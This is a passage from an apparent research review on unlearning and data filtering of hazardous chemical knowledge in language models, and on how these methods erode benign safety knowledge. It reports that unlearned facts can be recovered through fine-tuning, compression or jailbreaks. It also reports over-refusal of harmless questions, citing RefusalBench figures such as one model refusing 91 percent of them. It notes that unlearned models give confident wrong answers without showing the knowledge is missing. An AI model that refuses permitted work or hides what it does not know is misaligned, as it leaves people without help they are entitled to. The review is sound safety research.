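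The two results are compatible because HAZOP worksheets use a lot of stock language. A scenario can mention high pressure, a closed valve and a possible release, as an expert's would, and still describe something that cannot happen in that plant. An engineer who skimmed such a worksheet might find it convincing. Gemini produced the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the best validity rate in the study, only about 13 of those would be valid, and the engineer would have to identify and reject more than 20 others. A worksheet from the Llama model costs about one cent, so the main expense is the engineer's time.

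The safeguards the models suggested were also mostly procedures, such as telling operators to check something. Operators may not follow a procedure, as happened at Belle, but an enclosure or a relief valve keeps working when they are tired or in a hurry. A good review should therefore suggest equipment as well as instructions.

Other studies of hazard analysis had similar results. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 percent of a model's responses, and that Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions GPT-4 listed for a system. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the risk assessments that ChatGPT and Gemini each carried out on their own, though ChatGPT generally did better.

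Better prompts may help. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, broke the task into steps and gave the model worked examples for a portable unit that produces drinking water. They aimed to support analysts in the early stages of a review rather than replace them.

The most useful overview comes from the medical-device field. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Models could quickly suggest hazards worth considering, but they missed rare ones and filled lists with generic or duplicate entries. Missing rare hazards is a serious fault because an experienced team will usually think of the common ones anyway.

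Gangopadhyay and colleagues also warn that many studies use public examples, which may have been in the models' training data. A model may only be repeating a plant's published analysis, so such studies could overstate how well models would do at an unfamiliar plant. *SAFARI* (2026) tests several frontier models using real hazard analyses from industry, but these analyses come from carmaking, where engineers are more concerned with brakes and steering than with toxic gas.

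### Laboratory scenes and sensor readings

A written question usually points to the hazard, but in a laboratory or plant someone has to notice it first. *LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models that can interpret images and text, including three designed to control robots. On average, the models did 32 percent worse on safety questions about professional laboratories than on general multiple-choice questions. They had particular trouble interpreting hazards and planning around them.

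The comparison changes both the subject and the type of question, since the laboratory questions were more open-ended. It therefore can't show how much of the drop came from weak safety knowledge and how much from having no answers to choose from. The drop is still a reason to be careful with multiple-choice scores, including those on WMDP, because a model may pick the right precaution from a list but fail to suggest it when a chemist asks for help.

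Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested whether models notice danger from several moderate exposures at once. Safety professionals sometimes add up exposures to substances with similar effects on the body. They divide each concentration C by its exposure limit L and add the results:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

A total above 1 is a reason for concern even if every substance is below its own limit. One of Iqbal's examples has carbon monoxide at 56 ppm against a limit of 70, carbon dioxide at 1,640 against 2,000, fine dust at 44 against 55, and solvent vapours at 810 against 1,000. The ratios add up to 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23.

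Iqbal wrote 60 scenarios. In 20 of them several readings were high but below their limits, in another 20 a single reading exceeded its limit, and in the rest the model had to identify the kind of hazard that a pattern of readings suggested. Iqbal gave each scenario to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and a small Llama model three times as a table and three times as prose, for 1,800 answers in all. The models recognised a single reading over its limit at least 97.5 percent of the time. When several readings were high together, the models mostly listed each as within its limit and concluded that the air was safe.

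Iqbal's abstract describes this as a consistent failure to give any warning, but the detailed scores are more mixed. DeepSeek scored 59 percent for recommending the right action in the combined scenarios, while GPT-4o and Kimi scored zero. Iqbal also found that the models correctly described each reading as below its limit, yet the scoring program gave them only 0 to 29 percent for that comparison. Iqbal checked 30 answers by hand and agreed with the program on all of them, so the low scores may reflect a strict definition of a correct comparison.

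The standard for a right answer is also open to question. Carbon monoxide and dust harm the body in different ways, so adding them together is a rough precaution at best. Iqbal gives 70 ppm as the level of carbon monoxide that NIOSH considers immediately dangerous, but NIOSH's figure is 1,200 ppm. OSHA's legal limit for an eight-hour shift is 50 ppm, so the 56 ppm in the example would already be too high for a full working day. The models seem to have accepted the limit in the prompt, which a knowledgeable adviser would have questioned.

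That habit is worrying in an adviser, because workers who ask for help often have an outdated or wrong limit in mind. The failure to add exposures together matters less in practice, since simple software can add them and sound an alarm.

### Refusals of legitimate questions

A model can also fail to help by refusing to answer, but the main scores in most of these tests don't separate refusals from mistakes. In *ChEmREF*, for example, Phi-4 scored only 25.2 percent for its response advice, less than half GPT-4o's score, although the two had similar exam results. It's unclear from the score alone whether Phi-4 gave poor advice or refused some questions about dangerous chemicals.

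If a chatbot already refuses to discuss phosgene exposure, its users lose little when the developer removes the knowledge. But a developer can relax an overcautious refusal, or lift it for hospitals and water plants, while a model that lacks the facts needs more training or a document that supplies them. A refusal is also less dangerous than a confident mistake, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

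No published test seems to measure how often current models refuse safety questions about phosgene, hydrogen cyanide or chlorine. The closest evidence comes from a biology test, *RefusalBench*, which uses 141 research prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set share the same framing, but one is harmless, one is borderline and one is open to misuse. This makes it easier to tell whether a model's refusals depend on the level of biological risk or only on the topic. In May 2026, refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across 19 leading models.

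Nine of the models refused at least 95 percent of a separate group of clearly dangerous prompts. Among these nine, Grok 4.20 refused 3 percent of the harmless prompts and Kimi K2.6 refused 91 percent. *RefusalBench* measures how well a model tells the two kinds of prompt apart by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless prompts from its refusal rate on dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 therefore scores at least 92 points, and Kimi K2.6 at most 9. Kimi K2.6 would refuse most of a researcher's ordinary biology questions, even if it could answer them.

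These results show that a model can refuse obviously dangerous requests without refusing most harmless ones, but not that it can do so for chemical safety, where the dangerous and the harmless question may be the same. If models are as inconsistent in chemistry as in biology, the choice of chatbot could matter more to a nurse treating a patient exposed to phosgene than whether the developer removed chemical knowledge from the model.

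*onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, tests models on requests about making substances. Its score is the geometric mean of the share of harmless requests a model answers and the share of controlled ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero, because one of the two shares is zero. The same method would work for questions about leaks and exposure. To separate refusal from ignorance, researchers could also give each model a multiple-choice version of the questions it refuses. If a model declines to explain the delay in phosgene symptoms but picks the correct delay from a list, its refusal is not due to a lack of knowledge.

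### How much safety professionals use AI

The quality of models' safety advice matters because many US organisations already use AI in their safety programmes. The National Safety Council's *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly* (2026) describes a survey of 1,053 US professionals in safety, operations and risk management. Twenty percent said AI was a large part of their organisation's safety programme, and another 62 percent reported moderate or limited use. Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026) lists energy and chemicals among the leading industries for AI adoption.

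The survey counts more than chatbots as "AI", which limits what these figures show about the use of language models. A company that uses software to predict injuries counts as a user even if nobody there has asked a language model about chlorine. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software, so it has an interest in showing that adoption is widespread.

Fire services seem to use AI mainly for office work. In FireRescue1's *Strategic Scan insights*, two researchers discuss a survey of 156 fire chiefs and other leaders. More than two-thirds used AI to proofread and revise documents, but only five reported using it for command and strategy during an incident. Only 14 percent of departments had a formal policy on AI, which leaves much of its use to individual judgment. About 47 percent planned to adopt AI in operations, mostly for planning and data analysis rather than decisions at the scene.

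Individual accounts suggest that paperwork is the usual starting point in industry too. A safety professional writing for the American Society of Safety Professionals began with the free version of ChatGPT and found that a policy or training outline took one day instead of three. In *How to Use AI to Preserve and Expand EHS Knowledge*, Brandon (2026), who directs safety at the chemical adhesives company Hexion, writes about using AI to preserve what experienced staff know. This could have helped at Belle before 85 people retired, although someone would still have had to ask them why the phosgene hoses needed changing.

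Many safety professionals already use AI, but there is little evidence that they use it to decide what to do about a toxic gas. Removing this knowledge from AI models would probably do more damage through training material and hazard reviews than through advice during a leak. A fact missing from a training course could matter for years, because trainees would have no reason to notice the gap.

### Whether people should use manuals instead

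One response to the test scores is that professionals should consult manuals, not chatbots. Chemical safety specialists were debating this within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. A member of one of their mailing lists complained of "generalized warnings that smack of SDS boilerplate", meaning the stock phrases in safety data sheets, and predicted that following them would end in disaster. Stuart (2022), in *ChatGPT and Chemical Safety*, replied that a chatbot could not be expected to provide a professional risk assessment, but that a well-informed chatbot might be a starting point.

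There is a strong case for using a manual where one exists and the user knows where to look in it. Experts have reviewed it, it gives the same answer every time, and an investigator can later check which edition the plant was using. A chatbot offers none of this by default. *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar* (Toreki, 2025) relays a Reddit user's claim that ChatGPT recommended that mixture, which gives off chlorine. The claim is unconfirmed, but no reputable manual would contain such a mistake.

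On the other hand, the Emergency Response Guidebook is 400 pages long, and Surana and colleagues began their work because responders have trouble searching it quickly. The welder with a cough has no reason to open a manual but might describe the cough to a chatbot. A good chatbot would ask whether the metal had been cleaned with solvent and send the welder to hospital. Without a chatbot, someone like this would often search the web or wait to see whether the cough goes away.

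Having a model read the manual would combine some advantages of both, but models also make mistakes when reading. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026), the best of four older models correctly extracted 84 percent of the information from safety data sheets.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to use a chatbot as the final authority on an exposure limit or a treatment, but a much weaker reason not to use one to work out what might be wrong, find the right manual or prepare questions for a hazard review.

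Siddique argues that an AI draft can harm a hazard review by narrowing what human analysts look for. Reviewers tend to accept the draft's categories and check its entries instead of searching for hazards it left out. They may also doubt a hazard they found themselves if the model didn't list it. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may allow less time for the review.

In Siddique's model these effects multiply. Suppose a team working alone would find 70 percent of the hazards, a language model would find 40 percent, and the two find hazards independently. If they work separately and combine their lists, they miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent and find 82 percent. Now suppose the team starts from the language model's draft, and three of the effects each reduce the team's own ability to find hazards by a fifth. The team's own share falls to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 36 percent, and the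 two together find only about 61 percent, less than the team would have found alone.

Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort checking an AI draft, but this figure is only illustrative, and Siddique's theory needs testing. The general concern about overreliance on AI has experimental support. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Safety professionals seem to share the concern, since 65 percent of those surveyed by the National Safety Council named overreliance as a key risk.

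The harm from removing knowledge would also depend on whether engineers use the model before or after doing their own analysis. If a model no longer knew that phosgene seeps through PTFE, its draft would probably leave out the corroded hose, and a team working from that draft would be less likely to think of it. Siddique suggests that engineers could complete their own analysis first and then ask the model what they missed. The team would still lose anything the model might have added about the hose, but the model's omission could not affect the analysis they had already done.

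## Unlearning experiments and the loss of adjacent knowledge

Whether a model would lose a fact like phosgene's passage through PTFE depends on how narrowly a developer can target the unlearning. Researchers have tested this mostly on viruses, computer security and encyclopedia articles, and lately on WMDP-Chem. In most experiments the model also lost benign knowledge, especially knowledge closely related to the target, but how much it lost varied greatly with the method.

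### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. RMU, the unlearning method Li and colleagues published with WMDP, changes the model's weights so that hazardous text produces activations the later layers can't use.

Take one layer. Let M(x) be its activations for a text x in the model that the developer is changing, and M₀(x) its activations for the same text in a frozen copy of the original. RMU's forget loss is:

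forget loss = average of ‖M(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

The double bars stand for the size of the difference, u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c sets how far to push. Training lowers this loss by moving the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. A passage on one virus then looks to the later layers like a passage on any other. The retain loss holds the rest in place:

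retain loss = average of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖² over the retain set

It is zero when the changed model processes the retain texts exactly as the original did. Training minimises the two together:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

A larger α protects the retain texts more strongly but makes forgetting harder. After a search, Li and colleagues chose 5,000 for a model with 7 billion weights and 7 for one with 34 billion, so a developer can't simply copy the setting from one model to another.

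Those values come from a version of the paper that calls the method CUT. Later studies call it RMU, and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 3,668 questions in the benchmark instead of 4,157, with 408 on chemistry. The methods also differ. CUT has the same retain loss, but its forget loss uses the target M₀(x) + c·h instead of RMU's c·u. Li and colleagues found the direction h by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at penetration testing" from those for "You are a novice at penetration testing", and did the same for other topics. They meant CUT to push the model towards a beginner's understanding, whereas RMU scrambles the activations. The 2024 results below are for CUT.

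### Why damage spreads

Both losses act on activations, and different facts share most of their activations. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight changes that would make a model forget that the capital of France is Paris. By their measure, the same changes would also make it forget, 84 percent as strongly, that the capital of Spain is Madrid. Training makes "Paris" less likely partly by removing the fact itself, and partly by removing the model's knowledge of what "capital" means or that the word "is" calls for an answer.

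The arithmetic for a single layer shows why. One training step changes the layer's weights by roughly the product of the incoming activations a and an error signal g:

ΔW = −η g aᵀ

Here η is the size of the step. When another text arrives with activations b, the layer's output shifts by:

ΔW b = −η g (a·b)

The number a·b measures how much the two sets of activations overlap. It is large for two sentences about capital cities, and probably also for a sentence about chlorine injuring soldiers and one about chlorine injuring a waterworks operator. A recipe overlaps much less with either, but it shares grammar and common words with them, so the overlap is rarely zero. The retain loss can correct the resulting shifts, but only for texts that resemble the retain set.

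Sondej and Yang think this also explains why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They cite Deeb and Roger, who recovered supposedly unlearned facts by training models on different facts from the same field. This shouldn't work if unlearning had deleted the facts. More likely, unlearning broke general concepts that both groups of facts depend on, and the extra training repaired them. On this account, part of the fall in a hazard score is collateral loss. Someone asking a chatbot about a leak can't repair that loss, although an attacker who has the weights can.

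### Virology and computer security in the 2024 results

Li and colleagues unlearned biological and cyber knowledge from two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They checked what else changed with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The table gives scores in percent, and random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
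|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cyber | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| WMDP-Chem (not a target) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |

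Both models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the scores themselves are outdated, but the pattern is still informative. The hazard scores fell to near chance and the overall MMLU score held up well, but introductory virology scores fell to the level of guessing in both models. Yi-34B also lost 38 points in computer security.

Virology accounts for only 166 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, so Zephyr-7B's 29.5-point fall in virology lowers its overall score by only about a third of a point. A developer who checked only the overall score would have seen a small, apparently harmless decline. Process safety is not an MMLU subject, so its loss would barely show up in that score.

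The loss of adjacent knowledge was partly due to the choice of retain set. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which gave the method little information about where hazardous biology ends and ordinary virology begins. They had also collected biology and computing texts for this purpose, but unlearning worked better without them, because training on text close to the target retaught the model what it was supposed to forget. This conflict would be worse for toxic gases, because a retain set that protects advice on phosgene exposure has to include what phosgene does to people.

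Li and colleagues also tried CUT on school and university subjects. When they unlearned law from Zephyr-7B, its score in jurisprudence, which they wanted it to retain, fell from 71.3 to 32.4 percent. When they unlearned physics, its mathematics score fell only from 34.6 to 33.5 percent, although it was already close to chance and had little room to fall. The law result suggests a similar risk in any field where the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep share vocabulary.

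Some of the collateral loss may come from WMDP itself. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters looked at 128 of the cyber questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. A model that started at 58 percent, kept its knowledge on those 20 and could only guess at the other 108 would score:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128 ≈ 0.30

A score of 25 percent therefore suggests that a model has lost harmless knowledge too. The forget texts also match the cyber questions poorly. *SHRED* (2026) finds that only 46.1 percent of the correct answers to cyber questions share even one longer keyword with the forget texts, often by coincidence, compared with 92.9 percent for biology. To get the cyber score down to chance, a method has to damage knowledge that the forget set hardly mentions, so developers who aim for a near-random score are partly selecting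 for collateral loss.

### Measuring the distance

If the damage from unlearning depends on overlap with the target, it should fade with distance from the target but still reach other subjects. Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested this in *PreUnlearn*, using Wikipedia text on ten topics. They built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, unlearned each set separately, and compared the effects on the forgotten passages, other passages about the same topic, and the nine remaining topics.

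In the part of the study that used test questions, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the target, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on distant topics, so distant topics suffered almost as much as the same topic. But these results come from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and one blunt method, gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly. Su and colleagues ran it without a retain loss, so nothing protected the rest of the model's knowledge. As they expected, the damage depended on the method.

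For the other comparisons they used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Gradient ascent multiplied the perplexity of the forgotten passages by 12.85 on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Two milder methods multiplied it by no more than 1.65 on either model, so they did less damage but also forgot less. To compare methods fairly, Su and colleagues calculate how much of the effect leaks:

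leakage = log(perplexity ratio elsewhere) ÷ log(perplexity ratio on the target)

For Llama-3.1-8B under gradient ascent, the average ratios were 5.20 on the target, 3.80 on the same topic and 2.42 on distant topics. Leakage was therefore about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for distant topics, compared with zero on both for a perfectly selective method.

Su and colleagues also found that they could predict much of this leakage before unlearning, mainly from how similar the forget texts were to the texts they wanted to protect. For Llama-3.1-8B under gradient ascent, their best predictors explained about 70 to 80 percent of the variation in leakage on held-out topics. A developer could run a similar check with chlorine safety data sheets as the protected texts, and change the forget set if the check predicted high leakage.

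Standard tests can miss even severe damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) studied four unlearning methods, including RMU, that left models with good scores on standard tests. The researchers took keywords from the forget sets and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For instance, if a forget text explained how to mix ingredients for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. On up to 75.2 percent of these questions, the unlearned model's answer got the lowest score, 1 out of 10, although the original model could answer them. The low-scoring answers were typically incomplete or gibberish.

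Ko and colleagues also trained a separate model to search for questions on unrelated subjects that an unlearned model would fail. The unlearned model's answers to up to 98.7 percent of the questions it found received the lowest score. Because the search kept only questions that already seemed to produce failures, this figure shows that there are gaps in knowledge far from the target, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter them. The 75.2 percent is more informative, since Ko and colleagues wrote those questions without looking at the unlearned model's answers.

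Their study also leaves out the loss that matters most for toxic gases, that of benign knowledge contained in the forget texts. They discarded any question that those texts could answer because they regarded its loss as intended. If a forget set explained that phosgene's symptoms are delayed, a model's failure to answer a nurse's question about the delay would not count as collateral loss.

To fix this, Ko and colleagues added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. This recovered some of the answers but made the removal of harmful content less effective. New gaps also appeared elsewhere in the model's knowledge.

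To test this overlap, Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, assembled 2,583 pairs of texts, each with a harmful and a benign use of the same concept. They trained models on both, then tried to make them unlearn only the harmful half, with the benign half available as the retain set. With gradient ascent on a small Qwen model, the similarity between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.12 on harmful questions and from 0.70 to 0.09 on benign ones. The model lost the benign uses at least as thoroughly as the harmful ones, even though the training was meant to protect them.

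This comparison measures shared wording, so it penalises correct answers that are worded differently. Kale and Harris therefore also had a language model judge how harmful and how helpful the answers were. None of the four methods, including RMU, separated the two uses as well as a model trained only on the benign texts. The results varied more with the concept and the model than with the method, so it is risky to predict a result for chemistry from one for cybersecurity, the most common concept in the set.

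### What happens when researchers unlearn chemistry

Li and colleagues did not target chemistry for unlearning, but the WMDP-Chem scores in their table still fell by about four points. Some chemistry questions may draw on the same knowledge as biology questions, or the unlearning may also have damaged unrelated knowledge.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested seven methods of unlearning WMDP-Chem, including its own, MANSU, on two models with about 8 billion weights each. It scored the models on the targeted questions and on a "retain split" of WMDP questions that the method was supposed to leave unaffected. The table gives the scores, in percent, for five of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B.

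| Method | Targeted questions | Questions to keep | MMLU, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 53.3 | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent on three layers | 42.7 | 42.6 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 26.9 | 53.8 |
| SimNPO | 23.3 | 24.1 | 19.5 |
| LUNAR | 48.1 | 47.9 | 57.1 |
| MANSU | 33.3 | 39.8 | 58.4 |

NPO and SimNPO train the model to treat the forget texts as bad answers, while LUNAR redirects the model's activations. With every method except MANSU, accuracy fell about as much on the questions the model was meant to keep answering as on the targeted ones. SimNPO reduced chemistry accuracy to chance by damaging the model so badly that it scored below chance on MMLU.

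MANSU did better because it changes much less of the model. It traces which layers contribute most to the hazardous answers and changes only those, avoiding the weights within them that matter most for the retain set. It lowered the score on the targeted questions by 20.0 points and the MMLU score by only 1.9, but the score on the questions to keep still fell by 13.5 points.

The column of questions to keep is the closest measure of adjacent chemical knowledge, but it is a weak one. Both sets of questions come from WMDP, and the original model scored the same on each, so the kept questions may be hardly more benign than the others. Sadhu and colleagues report only the overall MMLU score, not the scores for its chemistry subjects. The overall score fell by only 1.9 points, but Zephyr-7B lost all its measurable virology knowledge with a smaller fall.

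The study focused mainly on compression. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, and rounding can cancel the tiny changes that unlearning makes. After gradient ascent on the other model, Qwen-3-8B, compression raised the WMDP-Chem score from 23.7 to 29.4 percent. A developer could therefore lose adjacent knowledge through unlearning and still deploy a model that has regained some of the hazardous knowledge. MANSU makes larger changes so that they survive rounding, and the WMDP-Chem score of the model treated with it fell slightly further after compression.

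### Wrong answers and refusals

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that researchers treat a lower WMDP score as a sign of stronger unlearning. Under this rule, a model that confidently picks the wrong option does as well as one that declines to answer, even though the wrong answer could mislead someone who needs advice.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, gave Qwen2.5-14B and several altered versions of it biology questions from WMDP without the answer options, and another language model judged the written replies. The RMU version answered 8.4 percent of the hazardous questions correctly, refused 0.4 percent and answered 91.2 percent wrongly. The original model had already answered 56.7 percent wrongly. Unlearning made wrong answers much more common, with almost no sign in the replies that the model lacked the knowledge.

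The results on adjacent virology matter more for benign users. All figures in the table are percentages, and "wrong" covers responses that were neither correct nor refusals.

| Version | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3 | 0.0 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 24.7 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
| Refusal training | 21.7 | 48.2 | 30.1 |
| Token Inoculation | 29.5 | 30.1 | 40.4 |

RMU's score fell from 34.3 to 24.7 percent, which is 16 fewer correct answers on 166 questions. Lee and colleagues ran each version only once in this test, so chance may account for part of the difference. Li and colleagues also found a fall in 2024, and it was much larger.

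Refusal training led to fewer correct answers than RMU, but its failures were easier to notice. Suppose someone has breathed phosgene, feels fine and asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor. If it refuses, they know they still need an answer and may call a poison centre. If it wrongly tells them that symptoms would have appeared within an hour, they may go to bed, because they don't know enough to recognise the mistake.

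Wrong answers are less dangerous when they break down into nonsense, because readers can tell not to rely on them almost as easily as if the model had refused. Ko and colleagues saw many such replies, and Li and colleagues' unlearned Yi-34B produced gibberish when they attacked it with jailbreaks. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of RMU's wrong answers were nonsense and how many were fluent. A future test should count the fluent ones separately, because they are the problem for safety advice.

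At least some of the wrong answers were coherent enough to contain details useful to an attacker. At least one of three judging models flagged actionable material, such as quantities or procedures, in 13.8 percent of the RMU model's replies to the hazardous questions. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were actionable, the share was 38.7 percent, compared with 88.7 percent for the original model. That is a large reduction, but a much smaller one than a WMDP score near chance would suggest.

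Lee and colleagues propose Token Inoculation, a method that keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model. They insert a special marker before hazardous sentences during further training, then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. Ordinary users never get the marker. The model refused 87.9 percent of the hazardous questions. When it answered a virology question, it was right about 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for RMU.

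They also tested whether retaining hazardous knowledge helps a model refuse the right questions. In 24 training runs, they varied the share of correct answers behind the marker from 30 to 100 percent. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing benign ones, with a correlation of 0.54. A model may need information about what makes a question about phosgene dangerous to distinguish an attacker's question from a nurse's. If so, removing that information could weaken refusals, the safeguard developers would otherwise rely on.

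Token Inoculation still refused 30.1 percent of ordinary virology questions, which would frustrate clinic staff. It also offers no protection once an attacker has the weights, which is when the case for removing the knowledge is strongest. Developers could combine the two approaches by unlearning the facts and then training the model to admit that it can't help with phosgene. That would not restore the lost advice, but it might make the missing knowledge much less dangerous.

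### More selective methods

Defenders of unlearning can argue that imprecise methods cause these losses. RMU treats everything in a hazardous passage as hazardous, including the grammar, so a method that targeted only the dangerous content should do less harm. Sondej and Yang's CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) tries to do this by reducing the overlap, a·b, before changing any weights.

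CIR assumes that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to the fact it is supposed to remove. It finds the main directions that the activations share and subtracts them:

a′ = a − Σ (a·pᵢ) pᵢ

Each pᵢ is one of these shared directions. CIR removes the average activation, then 24 further directions. It does the same to the error signals, with 36 directions, and updates the weights using only what is left. In the Paris example, the parts for "capital" and for English grammar should mostly disappear, leaving something closer to the link between France and Paris.

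Sondej and Yang tested CIR on biological and cyber knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, then attacked the model by training it on other facts from the same field. They report that CIR reduced accuracy after the attack more than 30 times as much as the best rival, with a thirtieth of the general damage. The first ratio is large partly because the rivals produced almost no lasting reduction. Still, CIR had to stop once the model's error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent, while the rivals could go up to 3 percent. Under the same 0.1 percent limit, no rival lowered accuracy by more than one point.

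That is an advance in precision, and it weakens any argument that the losses of 2024 were unavoidable. But the measure of damage was again an average over encyclopedia text. Sondej and Yang do not report virology scores or answers to benign questions close to the target, so it is unknown how well CIR performed on either.

Ronchetti's method starts from the benign side. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, runs benign questions from a dual-use field through the model and records which directions their activations use. It then blocks any weight change along those directions. If the columns of V are the directions to protect, the method multiplies every change ΔW by:

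P = I − VVᵀ

For activations b that lie entirely within the protected directions, Pb is zero, so the change does not affect them. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, only about 8 percent of the dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation in activations from the benign questions, which left most dimensions available for unlearning.

One version of the method cut the share of hazardous requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with from 22.5 to 3.9 percent. The model still complied with every benign request in the test. Ronchetti calls this 100 percent accuracy, but the test measured only whether the model complied, so a wrong answer about phosgene would still count as a success.

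The hazardous knowledge also stayed largely in place. Qwen3.5-4B's score on the cyber part of WMDP fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. On Granite-4.2-3B, the same version lowered the WMDP cyber score from 38.4 to 28.1 percent, but the MMLU score also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3. That version had almost no effect on SmolLM3-3B, which rarely refused anything to begin with. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly strengthens existing refusals. That may make it a good safeguard for a chatbot, but a jailbroken model would still have the dangerous knowledge.

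*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes another method, which leaves the weights unchanged and redirects activations while the model runs. It lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP cyber score from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, and MMLU only from 58.9 to 58.1. A developer could presumably switch the redirection off for vetted users. As with CUT, however, it is hard to tell from the overall MMLU score whether the model lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

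The delay before phosgene's symptoms appear is a single fact that both an attacker and a nurse could use, so even a perfectly precise method cannot remove it for one and keep it for the other. Precision helps only when the facts are separate, as when a developer wants to remove a fact about Paris and keep one about Madrid. If the forget set contains the phosgene fact, a precise method will remove it more thoroughly than a crude one. The best way to protect such a fact is to leave it out of the forget set, which means someone has to decide which facts about each gas are worth the risk of keeping.

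### How much carries over to toxic gases

The same mechanism should apply to toxic gases, because activations overlap in every subject, but the size of the loss is much harder to predict from other subjects. Li and colleagues think that biology contains a good deal of mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, which developers could remove without much harm to defenders. They consider computer security more thoroughly dual-use. Toxic gases seem closer to computer security, since safety advice relies most on the same general properties that make up the largest category of WMDP-Chem. If a developer made a model unlearn that whole benchmark, a loss about as large as the one in virology would not be surprising.

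A narrower forget set could do much less damage. A developer might target only synthesis, procurement and ways to avoid detection, and use safety manuals as the retain set, but none of these experiments tried that. Sadhu and colleagues did not report results by category, so it is unclear whether performance fell as much on questions about properties as on questions about synthesis.

Unlearning may also affect facts about common chemicals differently from specialised virology. Mild unlearning might leave warnings about chlorine and bleach intact because they appear in so many ordinary texts. A model might easily lose facts about phosgene hoses, which appear in far fewer places.

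Model size could also matter. These experiments used models with about 3 to 34 billion weights, which are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. A stronger model might work out from general chemistry that a gas which forms hydrochloric acid in moist air will corrode steel. It could not work out CDC's recommended monitoring time for phosgene this way, because the recommendation doesn't follow from chemistry alone.

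None of these studies included questions about gas leaks, badge readings or hazard analyses, and no published experiment appears to have compared answers to process-safety questions before and after unlearning. Researchers could readily make this comparison by unlearning WMDP-Chem from an open model with several methods, then asking each version open-ended questions drawn from safety manuals and accident reports. Chemical safety specialists would mark each reply as correct, refused, obviously broken or plausible but wrong. About 300 questions would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent correct.

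The choice of questions would matter as much as the number. Some should cover phosgene's effects on the body, where the overlap with an attacker's needs is greatest, some should cover hoses and trapped liquid, and others should cover a gas outside the forget set, such as ammonia. If only the answers about phosgene's effects got worse, a better forget set might solve most of the problem, but if the answers about ammonia also got worse, the method itself would be at fault and editing the forget set would not be enough.

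## Data-filtering experiments and facts supplied from documents

Data filtering happens before training, so it should do less accidental damage than unlearning does to facts that merely share activations with the targeted knowledge. But a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the filtering has to be automated, and the software will sometimes discard a safety text because it resembles a hazardous one.

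### How a filter chooses

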